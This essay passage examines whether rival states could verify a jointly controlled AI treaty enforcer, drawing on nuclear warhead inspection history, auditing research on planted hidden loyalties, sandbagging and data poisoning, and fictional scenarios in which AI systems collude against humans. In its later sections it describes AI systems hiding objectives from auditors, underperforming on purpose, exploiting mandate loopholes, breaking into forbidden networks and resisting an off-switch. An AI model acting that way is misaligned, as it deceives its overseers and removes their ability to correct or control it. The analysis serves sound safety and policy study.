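Britain and Norway are allies, so their project could test the engineering without much political risk. It still had secrets to protect, because Norway has no nuclear weapons and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help it acquire any. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) reports that the two countries designed an information barrier together and each built a prototype. The barrier consisted of a radiation detector and an electronic unit that showed a green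 or red light and then deleted its data.

Britain and Norway tested both prototypes in June 2009 in an exercise with a mock bomb containing radioactive cobalt. To avoid revealing secrets, the countries swapped roles, so Norway played the nuclear state and Britain sent the inspectors. The prototypes worked, but the host supplied all the equipment the inspectors used in the secure area, and the exercise did not include checking it for tampering.

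The design made such checks somewhat easier by using standard parts in separate modules. The inspectors could ask for replacements and examine them. After a measurement they could examine every module except the one that had processed the data, which held the secrets and was also the best place to hide a switch.

The participants behaved much as they would have in a real inspection. The British inspectors asked to measure the bomb outside its container, and the Norwegian hosts refused because they suspected a ploy. The inspectors later admitted that they had partly wanted a longer look at the bomb's shape. In another exercise in 2010, with Norway inspecting, the hosts would not explain how the container was built, so the inspectors could not judge whether their seals would hold or whether the hosts could fake the reading.

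The two countries later tested the instrument on real plutonium, in 2012 at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, and in 2014 on standard samples. They also wrote its software twice, once in an ordinary programming language and once in code much closer to what the chip runs, to see which version was easier to authenticate. But their 2015 report, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, describes the instrument as a research tool that would be difficult to use in a real inspection.

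Their most useful conclusion for a treaty between rivals is that trust and confidence are different. A state can be confident that it would notice cheating even if it trusts its rival very little. Both countries believe joint design helps build this confidence, provided the partners agree in detail on the hardware, the software and the data the device collects. They also found that it takes a lot of time and effort to authenticate a device and then guard it so that the check stays valid.

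### Chips too old to be rigged

These devices were hard to authenticate partly because they were complicated. One American system developed for the Trilateral Initiative used four computers to collect data and a fifth to combine it, and its successor ran on a version of Windows XP. Nobody could realistically check all that hardware and software for a hidden switch.

Kütt and Glaser built an information barrier for warhead inspections around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, has 4,237 transistors, while a modern one has billions. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip and mapped its complete circuit. The chip has too little computing power to hide much, and its designers in the 1970s had no reason to sabotage a warhead inspection decades later.

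The device compares a container with a template, which is a measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as real. Inspectors could choose that warhead at random from those mounted on missiles. The device sorts 262,144 detected gamma rays into 12 energy ranges. For each range, it squares the difference between the container's count and the template's count, then divides by the template's count. It adds the 12 results and rejects the container if the total is too high.

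Kütt and Glaser set the limit on the total at 100 for their tests. In an energy range where the template has 20,000 counts, chance typically shifts the count by about 140, which adds only about 1 to the total. An extra 1,500 counts would add about 112, enough to fail the container regardless of the other ranges.

Kütt and Glaser ran 150 measurements on a cobalt source that matched the template and 150 on the same source with a little caesium added. The scores of the two groups were clearly separate, and each measurement took two or three minutes. The parts cost about $250. But the tests used laboratory sources instead of warheads, and an inspector would still have to check that the chip in the box was a real 6502, not a modern imitation. Kütt and Glaser planned to look into X-ray microscopy for this. The device also needs parts besides the chip, and it has to store the template, which is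 itself secret.

### Comparing warheads without recording their secrets

Another approach is to avoid recording the secrets at all. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston argued that information barriers make inspection equipment so complex that it may be harder to trust. Their method adapts the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique for convincing someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

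The inspector has a reference warhead that both sides accept as real, and another that needs checking. Neutrons pass through each warhead onto an array of detectors that count them. Before the test, the host secretly loads each detector with a starting count, chosen so that a real warhead would bring the total to 5,000. Where a real warhead lets 3,000 neutrons through, for example, the host loads 2,000. If the warhead is real, every detector shows about 5,000, so the inspector sees a blank image and learns nothing about the design. If a fake lets 3,500 neutrons through at that spot, the detector there shows 5,500.

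The host could try to cheat by loading one array to suit the fake, so the inspector decides at random which array goes with which warhead. If the inspector puts the array made for the fake behind the reference warhead, both images come out wrong. The host therefore has a 50% chance of going undetected once and a 1 in 32 chance of doing so five times in a row. Glaser (2015) gives the inspector's confidence as 50% after one round and 95% after five.

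The method eases the conflict over access to equipment, because a detector that has been used on a real warhead holds no secrets and the inspector can take it home. But the host must still protect the loaded detectors before use, and a real warhead placed slightly off-centre would leave a pattern that gave away part of its shape. The host could also cheat by replacing the reference warhead with a second fake, because the two fakes would match. Sandia National Laboratories (2015), an American weapons laboratory, warned that guarding the reference between inspections would add significant constraints, but thought that letting inspectors choose equipment at the last minute could be valuable in other inspections.

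The results in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) were calculations. Researchers later demonstrated the method in a laboratory with cubes of steel and aluminium in place of warheads. The American Physical Society's *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* reported little progress since the 2014 paper and little need for it.

The lack of an accepted device after thirty years doesn't prove that one is impossible. The Trilateral Initiative ended for political reasons, and the newer ideas have never had to satisfy two hostile governments. But no government has yet relied on such a device for its security.

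### The inspections that worked

The superpowers successfully checked each other's weapons when the questions were simpler. American inspectors spent about two decades outside a Russian missile factory at Votkinsk, where they could X-ray any container large enough to hold a banned missile. Russian inspectors did a similar job outside a factory in Utah. The United States cut the wings off B-52 bombers that a treaty required it to give up, and left the planes in the Arizona desert, where Russia could see them.

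These methods worked because missiles and bombers are too large to hide in a small box, and an inspector can recognise one without learning how its warhead works. Negotiators of past treaties between the two countries chose limits that people with simple tools could verify. They limited missiles and aircraft and left the destruction of warheads unchecked. A treaty on AI could likewise limit things that inspectors can count, such as chips and data centres.

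### What carries over to data centres

Like a warhead's owner, a data centre's owner worries that inspectors might steal secrets, in this case an AI system's trained parameters or its users' data. The inspectors might be shown a harmless chatbot service while a forbidden training run is hidden from them.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes starting with human inspectors, as at Votkinsk. They would have continuous physical access to the chips and would first determine whether the chips were training new AI systems or running existing ones. Meanwhile, the coalition would develop tamper-resistant monitoring mechanisms on the chips. These would allow more uses of AI with fewer intrusive inspections, but both sides would have to trust the mechanisms. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which proposes building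 treaty checks into chips, has the same problem.

The Apple IIe's solution does not work for AI chips, which have far too many transistors for anyone to check one by one. Researchers have also shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by slightly changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, which adds no circuitry that a normal optical inspection would find. Old processors could still do small jobs, such as checking a seal or controlling a lock, but Washington and Moscow never agreed on a chip that both would trust, even for counting gamma rays.

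A design that engineers began to circulate in 2026 avoids shared chips. Each state uses only its own computers, and the two sets of machines communicate by light, with no electrical connection. A glass splitter, which contains no electronics, copies all data leaving the inspected state's building to a computer that belongs to the inspecting state. That computer may send home only a short fingerprint of each file, which identifies the file without revealing its contents. The inspected state can calculate the same fingerprint to check that nothing else is leaving.

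The inspecting state then picks files at random and uses its own computer, in a sealed room inside the data centre, to repeat the work that produced them. If 1% of the output broke the rules, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. If only 0.1% did, 300 checks would find none 74% of the time, so the inspectors would need thousands. Sampling is therefore better at catching routine cheating than a single important breach.

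Neither side has to authenticate or certify the other's machines in the usual way, because each relies on its own. But nobody has built the full system. It also suits AI systems that answer users much better than training, because a training run can go on for a long time without sending anything out, and repeating it might take the whole data centre.

### Why an armed device is harder

A joint enforcer should be easier to check than a warhead detector in one respect, because both states would own the hardware and neither would have to hide the design from the other. Planners of the Trilateral Initiative thought that facilities for converting plutonium would have to follow plans agreed by both sides, and the enforcer's buildings could do so from the start. But the enforcer's sensors would collect military secrets from both states, and neither state could be allowed to know the codes that command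 its weapons. The states would therefore still face a conflict over access to the parts that matter most.

The warhead instruments also measured one thing and could not order an attack. If one wrongly showed green, the inspectors would accept a fake warhead, but their seals, records and visits might still expose it. Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that a good inspection system combines many elements, each of which may be weak by itself. An enforcer could likewise use many kinds of evidence to decide whether a state had cheated. But if someone had tampered with the part that gives the order to fire, the attack might be over before anyone compared the evidence.

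An enforcer would also be much harder to keep trustworthy after its first inspection than a warhead detector, which inspectors could seal and bring out for a few minutes at a time. An enforcer that had to keep up with new weapons for decades would need repairs, replacement chips and new software. Each change would give somebody a legitimate reason to open it, and the states would have to authenticate it again afterwards.

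Having each state rely on its own computers works less well once the system is armed. If two monitors disagree about a file, the states can repeat the check and argue about the result, but if the American and Chinese halves of an enforcer disagree about whether to strike, a jointly built third system would have to break the tie. Otherwise a guilty state could veto its own punishment. Both states would have to trust that third system with far more at stake than a warhead count, and even perfectly authenticating its chips would not show them what the AI running on those chips had learned to do.

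## Whether an AI can be shown to serve the treaty and no one else

Developers train a modern AI system on examples instead of writing its rules line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well. Two states could watch every step of this together and still end up with an enforcer that did not serve their treaty.

One signatory might have planted a hidden loyalty in the enforcer, a disposition to serve that state against the enforcer's stated mandate. The enforcer might, for example, judge evidence fairly unless it incriminated China. Training might have left the enforcer with goals that neither state intended. If the states used their own AI systems to design the enforcer, those systems might have colluded to make it serve them instead.

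The states would look harder for some of these faults than for others, depending on whom each one hurts. A hidden loyalty helps the state that planted it, so that state will obstruct the search. Unintended goals threaten both states, which gives them a reason to share what they find. Collusion also threatens both, but the AI systems they would use to look for it may be colluding too.

### Why inspecting the weights is not enough

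Two states can easily check that they hold the same file of weights, but they cannot tell from the file how the system will act. Enthusiasts could map the entire 6502 chip in the Apple IIe warhead detector, but Llama 3.3, a language model that researchers often use to study hidden objectives, has 70 billion weights. No single weight encodes a rule such as "favour China", because each one contributes a little to many behaviours.

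The states could test the system by running it, but only in a sample of the situations it might meet. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 possible 20-word messages. The tests could easily miss a loyalty that appears only in one kind of crisis.

Knowing what an AI was trained on doesn't show that it will serve only the treaty, either. *Treaty-Following AI* mentions Defense Llama, a military model whose maker advertised that its training data included the norms of international humanitarian law. A buyer couldn't tell from this whether the model would refuse an unlawful order.

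### What auditors have found

The best evidence comes from games in which one group of researchers plants a flaw in a model and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. The American AI company Anthropic ran such a game in March 2025, training a language model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers and to keep quiet about doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams found the hidden objective. The team that failed had no access to the training data, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that the others' success relied heavily on samples of it.

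Auditors did much worse in a game that researchers from Britain's AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic played later that year. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the builders prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests. After 160 hours of work, the auditors had classified one model correctly, missing one of the underperformers and accusing all three honest models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models themselves, they classified two correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

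An enforcer with this flaw might overlook a hidden data centre that it could have found. False accusations are also a serious problem, because if auditors condemned a sound enforcer, each state might suspect the other of having corrupted it.

Taylor and colleagues did find a partial remedy. Training a model on a single correct answer to a test question brought out the full ability of both underperformers, although it sometimes improved honest models too. Auditors might therefore be able to remove such a flaw without proving it was there. But the tests had clear right answers, and the remedy may work less well on a model that underperforms to serve some goal than on one that researchers trained to underperform.

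Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so that they could repeat the audit thousands of times. They prepared 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, one of which was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. The agent made ten guesses per audit and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of audits using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best extra tool, in which a second AI model generated a large and varied set of prompts. Tools that examined the model's internal activity helped with some models, but less than the best prompting tools.

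On the models the researchers had made hardest to audit, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on plain conversation by more than about two percentage points. If ten attempts at such a model were independent, at least one would succeed 92% of the time. The auditors would have 100 guesses to check, but checking them is easier than coming up with the right one. The attempts are probably not independent, though, since the agent found some behaviours almost every time and others hardly ever.

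In the experiment closest to the treaty case, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one particular politician, but only when talking to users who already held extreme views. The models did this in about 70% of conversations with such users and almost never in others. Auditors who did not know whom the models served did not detect the loyalty with any of five standard methods, even when they knew which users triggered it. When they knew the politician, between 0% and 17% of the answers revealed the loyalty, depending on the model and the method.

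Auditors of a joint enforcer would know from the start whom to suspect, because a signatory that planted a hidden loyalty would plant one to itself. One clear admission might also be enough to expose it. If 10% of a system's answers revealed the loyalty, 30 questions would produce at least one such answer 96% of the time. But when Lamerton and Roger mixed the examples that trained the loyalty into a larger amount of ordinary training data, no method revealed it in more than about 3% of answers, and one model showed no sign of it in 150 answers.

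An audit can also wrongly suggest that a model is loyal to someone. When an automated auditor was told both the politician and the condition, the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits before anyone had trained it to be loyal.

Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate how worrying each of 100 random training conversations was. When an eighth of the data was planted, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were planted. When only about 3% was planted, one of the three with the highest rating was, which would still be enough to start an investigation. They warn that a more sophisticated attacker might write data that passes such a check.

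The signatories should therefore insist on reading the training data, and joint design lets them do so. There would be a huge amount to read if the enforcer were built from an existing American or Chinese model, because such models learn from much of the internet. Lamerton and Roger cite an experiment in which about 250 planted documents were enough to corrupt models with up to 13 billion weights. Some of the data would also describe each state's weapons and defences, which neither would want the other to see.

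All these models are much smaller than the system a treaty would need, and someone deliberately trained in each flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues think this deliberate training may make their models easier to audit than models whose flaws arise more diffusely.

### Whether AI systems keep to their mandate

An AI system can act against its makers' intentions even if nobody has corrupted it. According to Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Google DeepMind keeps lists of documented cases, with almost 100 entries. One cause is that developers train a system with a reward that only roughly matches what they want. Another is that a goal that suits them during training may produce behavior they don't want in a new environment. Goldstein adds that AI systems often behave unpredictably in situations unlike those in their training.

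Even rare lapses would matter in an enforcer, because it must be able to attack a state that breaks the treaty and so cannot simply refuse to attack anyone. If it exceeded its mandate in a hypothetical 5% of assignments, and each assignment carried the same risk, it would have a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten assignments.

*Treaty-Following AI* warns that AI agents might exploit loopholes in a treaty, whether or not a state had ordered them to. An enforcer could exploit its own mandate in the same way. For example, if the treaty required it to warn a state before striking but did not specify how long before, it might give only one second's warning.

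An enforcer could also ignore a limit outright. If its task were to check that nobody was hiding a training run, it might break into networks that the treaty had closed to it, simply because that would be a good way to find out. The state that discovered the break-in could not tell whether the enforcer was overzealous or secretly working for its rival, and if both states had nuclear weapons, they might act before getting an explanation.

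None of the systems on DeepMind's lists was trained to keep a treaty, and a narrower system with a carefully written mandate might do better. Still, such failures are a reason not to assume that an AI would follow its instructions more faithfully than human officials would. Tests might not settle the question, since Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that leading models can behave differently during evaluations.

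### An enforcer that cannot make promises

If the enforcer had goals of its own, the signatories would have a commitment problem with the enforcer itself. Goldstein applies Fearon's reasoning to AI systems that are about as powerful as people and whose goals conflict with ours. People would be the declining side, because the AI systems would probably keep getting stronger.

Goldstein expects this growth to come from more computing power, sudden jumps in ability and AI systems that improve AI systems. A joint enforcer would also grow stronger because the signatories would give it their weapons.

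The ten-step handover shows when this becomes dangerous. Suppose the two states would fight a disloyal enforcer together, the prize is worth 1, and a fight would destroy a fifth of it. After step one, the states have a combined force of 1.8 against the enforcer's 0.2, so they have a 90% chance of winning and a fight is worth 0.72 to them. After step four, their chance is 60%. A fight would then be worth 0.32 to the enforcer, so it could demand that much and leave the states with at most 0.68, less than they could have expected from fighting after step one.

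Stopping after step three would be safe, since the states could still hope for 0.76. But the enforcer cannot overpower a cheating state by itself until step four. So in this example, an enforcer strong enough to do its job is already slightly too strong for its makers to tolerate if they believe it has goals of its own. But step four would be safe if a fight destroyed at least 23% of the prize.

The signatories could install an off-switch, but they would have to do so while the enforcer was still weak and make sure that it could not disable the switch later. Goldstein points out that agreeing to an off-switch itself shifts power, because a system that people can switch off is less able to pursue its goals. An enforcer with goals of its own would therefore have a reason to resist.

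Goldstein's remedies include capping the growth of AI systems' abilities and stopping them from improving one another. Both would fit well into a treaty that already caps AI training, if the cap also covered the enforcer. But if the enforcer stayed the same while the states developed new weapons, it would eventually be unable to punish anyone, so the cap would have to apply to the states too.

The argument depends on the enforcer having conflicting goals. An enforcer that cared only about the treaty would have nothing to bargain for, however strong it became. Before step four, the states would want to know which kind they had.

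### Voting and shared faults

If several AI judges voted on each case, the vote would cancel out random mistakes but not a flaw they all share. The table shows how much voting helps if each judge is wrong 5% of the time, first when their mistakes are unrelated, and then with an added 2% chance in each case that a shared flaw makes them all fail.

| Number of judges | Wrong majority if mistakes are unrelated | Wrong majority with a 2% shared fault as well |
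|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 6.9% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 9 | 0.003% | 2.0% |

Using more than three judges helps very little. The 2% figure holds only if the fault occurs at random, but a state that discovered the fault could trigger it whenever it wanted to break the treaty.

Goldstein suggests building AI systems with very different designs, which might make it harder for them to act together against people. Different designs should also make shared faults less common, though AI judges from rival countries could still share some if they had learned from much the same text. A panel of one American, one Chinese and one jointly built judge, with one vote each, would provide some variety.

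If the American judge is secretly loyal to the United States and always clears it, a guilty United States escapes punishment whenever either of the other judges makes a mistake. This raises its chance of escape from 0.7% to about 10%. The threat of punishment would still deter breaches. In the 11-year example, the rising state gains 3 by breaking the deal, so an enforcer that misses 10% of breaches has to threaten a loss of just over 3.3.

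Wrongful punishment is a bigger worry. If the American judge always condemns China, an innocent China has about a 10% chance of being punished in each case, and a 64% chance of being punished at least once in ten cases. China could protect itself by secretly biasing its own judge in its favour. The two biased votes would cancel out, and the joint system would decide every case alone. So the vote protects both states only if at least one national judge is honest or both states can trust the joint system.

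### When AI systems design the enforcer

Voting and rival inspectors would be of little use if all the AI systems involved shared an interest that the states did not know about. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from April 2025, an American and a Chinese AI system secretly agree to support each other against the humans. Both are superintelligent or close to it, and their goals differ from each other's and from what their makers intended. Each persuades its own government that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both countries arm.

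In 2029, the two governments make peace. On the advice of the AI systems, they agree to replace both with a successor called Consensus-1, which is meant to want both countries to flourish. The American and Chinese systems design Consensus-1 and its hardware together. International monitors watch as the United States moves its chips to the new system, and China does much the same. But Consensus-1 embodies a bargain between the two AI systems rather than the two governments, and it inherits goals from both systems. With no rival left to stop it, it kills almost everyone in mid-2030.

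The monitors in the story confirm that the right program is running on the right chips. They don't find out what the program is for, and their governments rely on the two AI systems that designed it. In real life, joint design should protect each state from its rival, because each state's experts have a reason to look for the other side's tricks, but in the story the experts are AI systems and the tricks benefit both of them.

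In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario on the AI Futures Project's blog, two rival American AI systems spend a week examining each other's records and behaviour as a precaution. One of them is hostile to people, but it has already tampered with its own records and draws attention to everything suspicious about the other, so human scientists can't tell which to believe.

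The American government shuts down the hostile system after judging it probably dangerous. Chinese experts suspect that the verdict was political, partly because their own AI system, which is secretly allied with the hostile one, steers them towards that view. A real audit could raise the same suspicion if only one signatory's scientists ran it.

These stories are not evidence that collusion is likely. For the collusion in *AI 2027* to work, both AI systems have to be misaligned, keep their secret from everyone and trust each other. If either were loyal to its makers, it could expose the plan. But supporters of a joint enforcer cannot easily dismiss the possibility, since they expect AI systems to be much better than diplomats at finding bargains and making them last. Systems with that skill could also make a bargain with each other.

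The signatories could reduce the risk by keeping the most advanced AI systems out of the design. Forethought argues that an enforcing institution could work with AI systems not much more capable than people. Human engineers and older, better-understood models could then do more of the checking, but the enforcer might take longer to build, and the states' own systems could improve in the meantime.

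### How much verification is enough

Supporters reply that the signatories need enough verification, not perfect verification, but this leaves open how much is enough. The 11-year example gives a rough answer, because the declining state in it will sign if it is at least 92% sure that nobody will capture the enforcer. Suppose the only kind of capture that worries the state is a planted loyalty that works.

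Before any audit, the state thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has planted a loyalty in the enforcer. Auditors then search the enforcer and find nothing. If their methods catch 58% of planted loyalties, the best average in *AuditBench*, the state's estimate falls to 9.5%, which is slightly too high for it to sign. If they catch 75%, the share of teams that succeeded in Anthropic's game, the estimate falls to 5.9%, and the state can sign.

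The table shows the share of planted loyalties that auditors must be able to find at different levels of initial suspicion, assuming they never accuse a clean system. The last column is for a state well ahead in the AI race, which might need to be about 97% sure before it accepted an even split.

| Suspicion before the audit | Share auditors must find for 92% confidence | Share auditors must find for 97% confidence |
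|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 72% |
| 20% | 65% | 88% |
| 50% | 91% | 97% |

A state that planted a secret loyalty in the AI would try to make it hard to find, so the success rate of about 22% on the hardest models in *AuditBench* may be a better guide than 58%. That rate would be just high enough to reassure a declining state that initially saw only a 10% chance of a planted loyalty, but far too low for a leading state. Current audits can therefore reduce mild suspicion to an acceptable risk, but they cannot do much for rivals who strongly suspect each other. Those rivals would have to lower their suspicion before the audit, for example by choosing the training data together and monitoring all of the training.

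Mistakes and unintended goals call for a different kind of evidence, a long record of good behaviour in tests. If an enforcer makes no serious mistake in 300 simulated crises, its makers can be 95% confident that it would make one in less than 1% of such crises. But at a 1% failure rate, an enforcer that had to make 50 grave decisions over its lifetime would have a 39% chance of getting at least one wrong. About 3,000 tests without a serious mistake would let the makers be equally confident that this chance was below about 5%.

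Testing the system in simulated crises works only if it behaves the same way in real ones. The states could also give the enforcer limited powers at first and expand them as it built a record in real use. That would expose a careless or overzealous system, but one hiding its goals would have good reason to behave well until it was strong enough to pursue them. In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 waits an unusually long time before it turns on people, and by then most of them think alignment has been solved.

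## What past plans for jointly controlled force show

Between 1944 and 1962, American scientists and officials repeatedly considered giving nuclear weapons to an international police force. They had to work out where to base the force, who could order it to act and how to stop one country from seizing it. The builders of a jointly controlled AI enforcer would face the same questions. *Atoms for Police* (Musto 2020) recounts these plans using government archives. No such force ever existed, mostly because states whose consent mattered would not join. Governments have set up other kinds of shared force, though, and in some cases the partners deadlocked over using the force or one side captured it.

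### An arsenal in Canada

James Conant, the president of Harvard, helped direct the wartime research behind the atomic bomb. In May 1944, more than a year before the first test, he handwrote a plan for controlling the weapon after the war. An international commission would keep a stock of atomic bombs in Canada, together with an air force and 10,000 men to stop anyone from seizing them. The commission would decide whether to bomb a country that interfered with its work or tried to build its own bombs.

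Conant, who kept the plan to himself, thought one of those members might try to seize the arsenal. The guards would resist, and they could drop the bombs on the offender's territory, even if the offender was the United States or Canada. The bombs would therefore help protect the arsenal, because a failed attempt to capture it would be disastrous. But the plan also left 10,000 armed men able to threaten any city in the world, and the commission had no other force to stop them.

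By October 1945, after Hiroshima, he was more worried. He told Grenville Clark, a campaigner for world government, that the bomb was obviously ideal for an international force, but that some ideology or leader might capture the small group who held it. He would want such a force to have only enough bombs to destroy a few cities. With so few bombs, the force would be less dangerous in the wrong hands, but a great power might be more willing to defy it, which is the size dilemma again.

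### Stassen's 25 bombs

In November 1945, Harold Stassen, a former governor of Minnesota who had helped negotiate the United Nations Charter, proposed a UN air force with five squadrons of bombers and ten of fighters, stationed at five bases around the world. The United States would give each bomber squadron five atomic bombs, and after that nobody would make any more. UN scientists would inspect every country, and a tax on international travel would pay for the force. The plan required 25 bombs, but the United States had only about nine in the middle of 1946, according to figures its government released decades later.

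Stassen's rules would have made the force hard to capture from within. The airmen would be volunteers, and no country could supply more than a fifth of them, so plotters would need airmen from at least three countries to form a majority. A state that overran one base would get 5 of the force's 25 bombs, and Stassen thought it practically impossible for an outlaw to surprise all the bases at once. The rules offered less protection against a host country, whose army could surround a base without help from any of the airmen.

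Harold Urey, a Nobel Prize winner who had worked on the bomb, had raised the problem of where to base such a force a few weeks earlier. Americans would object to a base in Europe or Asia, he said, and people there would object to one in the United States. He asked about Africa, but thought that a nuclear force at some isolated spot would make everyone afraid of the UN, because another Hitler might get control of its weapons. He also said that if the UN bombed American factories for making illegal weapons, it would kill a great many innocent people and unite the country against it. He said he would rather face police officers with sidearms who could arrest him if he broke the law.

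Stassen replied that banning the bomb altogether would reward lawlessness, since even a small country that secretly built one could make demands of the great powers. This is the argument for giving an enforcer its own weapons. Urey's inspectors had no way to force a government to comply if it refused to let them arrest anyone.

George Fielding Eliot, a retired army officer, worried more about the airmen than about the hosts. He wrote in the *New York Herald Tribune* that the plan would give about 5,000 men the power of life or death over everyone else, and that their commanders would be the real masters of the future. He asked, "Who is to guard these guardians?" and said that such a force would need a strong belief in itself and its mission, which nobody could guarantee.

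An AI enforcer could do without most of the 5,000 men, although a plotter might then need to corrupt only the few engineers who maintained it. If it could destroy weapons without killing people, as the night-watchman essay imagines, it would also meet Urey's objection to punishing a whole city for its government's crime. But its weapons and computers would still have to be somewhere, and the host countries' armies could try to seize them.

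### Why three administrations dropped the idea

Musto found that the British and American governments privately opposed Stassen's plan, though some reporters expected Western leaders to adopt something like it. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, had told his cabinet three days before Stassen's speech that the veto would paralyse a nuclear-armed Security Council. Any of the five permanent members could use its veto to protect a small aggressor or itself.

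A committee of American officials reached the same conclusion in December. They thought the bomb was too destructive to use against a small state, or even to threaten one with. The UN could act against a great power only if all five permanent members gave up their vetoes, and the officials saw no likelihood that any of them would agree to expose itself to a UN bomb attack. They also feared that in a crisis the new organisation would be under so much pressure that it could hardly make a sensible decision.

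The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the American armed forces, pointed out in January 1946 that the UN had no territory of its own. They argued that if it divided its bombs among several hosts, it would give each of them "ready-made surprise weapons". They conceded that a shared pool of bombs might have some value without the veto.

They also had a lead to protect. In October 1945, their advisers had estimated that the United States was about five years ahead of everyone else and said that its security depended on staying ahead. The Soviet Union tested a bomb sooner than that, in August 1949. But while the lead lasted, the United States had the least reason to agree to joint control, even though its agreement mattered most. An AI enforcer would not remove that difficulty. As the Forethought example showed, a state with a 90% chance of winning a race has to be almost certain it can trust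 the enforcer before it accepts an even split.

Stassen tried again in 1956, when he was President Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, had sketched a distant future in which a Security Council without vetoes would control enough atomic weapons to outweigh any that a country had hidden. Stassen doubted that Americans would ever accept a body stronger than the United States. He proposed instead that the three nuclear powers each set aside a squadron for the UN. The American squadron would stay at a small base in the United States with an all-American staff, under the nominal command of an officer from a country such as Sweden. The UN could use a country's squadron only if that country voted in favor.

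Stassen explained that without safeguards, people might fear that the commander would become too powerful. But his safeguards left the force too weak to be worth capturing, and it could not have punished any of its three suppliers. He admitted that it might be largely symbolic. The State Department still worried that foreign officers would gain access to American weapons, and expected other countries to see the squadrons as either a threat to weak states or an empty gesture. Eisenhower never adopted the plan.

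The Kennedy administration wanted a UN peace force to guarantee its plan for general disarmament, and chose not to say whether that force would have nuclear weapons. Soviet diplomats objected that nothing would guarantee that the force served peace. They blamed the UN troops then in the Congo for the overthrow and murder of the country's prime minister, Patrice Lumumba. Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, asked what a force without nuclear weapons could do if somebody irresponsible had kept a few such weapons. The *Cincinnati Enquirer* raised the possibility that the force would be used against the United States. Moscow expected Washington to control the force, and some Americans expected it to be used against them, so fear of capture led to a refusal to join.

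### The Baruch Plan

The Truman administration had made a different proposal at the UN in June 1946, a plan for controlling atomic energy presented by the financier Bernard Baruch. An international authority would own or manage every mine and plant that could contribute to a bomb, and license and inspect the rest. The plan built on the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which the State Department had published in March. The report argued that police methods could not enforce a ban on the bomb because peaceful and military work on atomic energy are so alike.

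The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed guarding against capture by spreading the authority's nuclear plants among the major countries. If a government seized the plants on its own soil, everybody would know, and its rivals could take over the plants on theirs. The arms race would then restart with the countries roughly even. Designers of an AI enforcer could copy this by dividing its computers and weapons between the signatories. The protection would be weaker because a captured weapon might be ready to fire, whereas producing a bomb with a captured plant takes time.

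Baruch added a promise of punishment and insisted that no state could use its veto to escape it. Dean Acheson, the official who had overseen the earlier report, thought this was a mistake because the other powers could punish a great power only by going to war with it, whatever the voting rules were, and the demand was likely to drive the Soviet Union away. The Soviet Union did defend the veto, its main protection in an organisation where it expected to be outvoted.

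The two governments also disagreed about who should go first. Under the American plan, inspectors would survey every country's territory, including the Soviet Union's, while the United States kept its bombs until the system of control was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that all states first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Only the United States had any bombs, so it would have had to disarm before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing.

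In December 1946, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still failed. This time the weaker side, the Soviet Union, refused to join, and it could veto the plan in the Security Council.

Under the fallback rule for AI mergers, if one side hands over its resources and the other holds back, the new system acts for the side that complied. Such a rule would have eased part of the dispute over which side should act first. A neutral custodian could have returned the American bombs if the Soviet Union had refused to open its plants. But it could not have taken back the knowledge of how to make them, just as it could not take back a training method or a file of weights that an American company had shared with Chinese engineers. AI inspectors that reported only violations might have made it easier for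 Stalin's government to open its territory, if it trusted them to report nothing else.

### The army the Charter promised

The UN was supposed to have conventional forces from the start. Under Article 43 of its Charter, which Stassen had wanted to amend, member states promise to make troops available to the Security Council through special agreements. No state has ever concluded one.

The military chiefs of the five permanent members began negotiating the terms in 1946. The Soviet Union wanted all five to contribute identical forces. The others wanted contributions of roughly equal value, so that a naval power could supply more ships and a land power more soldiers. Identical contributions would have limited each country to what the weakest of the five could provide in each category, whereas flexible ones would have had the Americans supplying most of the aircraft and ships. The Soviet Union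 also wanted the forces to stay at home until the Security Council needed them, which would have kept American bombers away from UN bases near Soviet borders.

By 1948 the talks were permanently deadlocked, before the five governments could even disagree about using the force in an actual war. A finished force could not have acted against any of them anyway, because each had a veto. AI could make it easier to find equivalent contributions by comparing, say, a hundred bombers with a tank division more carefully than the chiefs did, and governments might accept the answer if each had its own system check it. The veto would be a harder problem. An enforcer with standing orders would not need permission in a crisis, but the states would have to give up their vetoes when they signed, which the officials of 1945 thought no great power would do.

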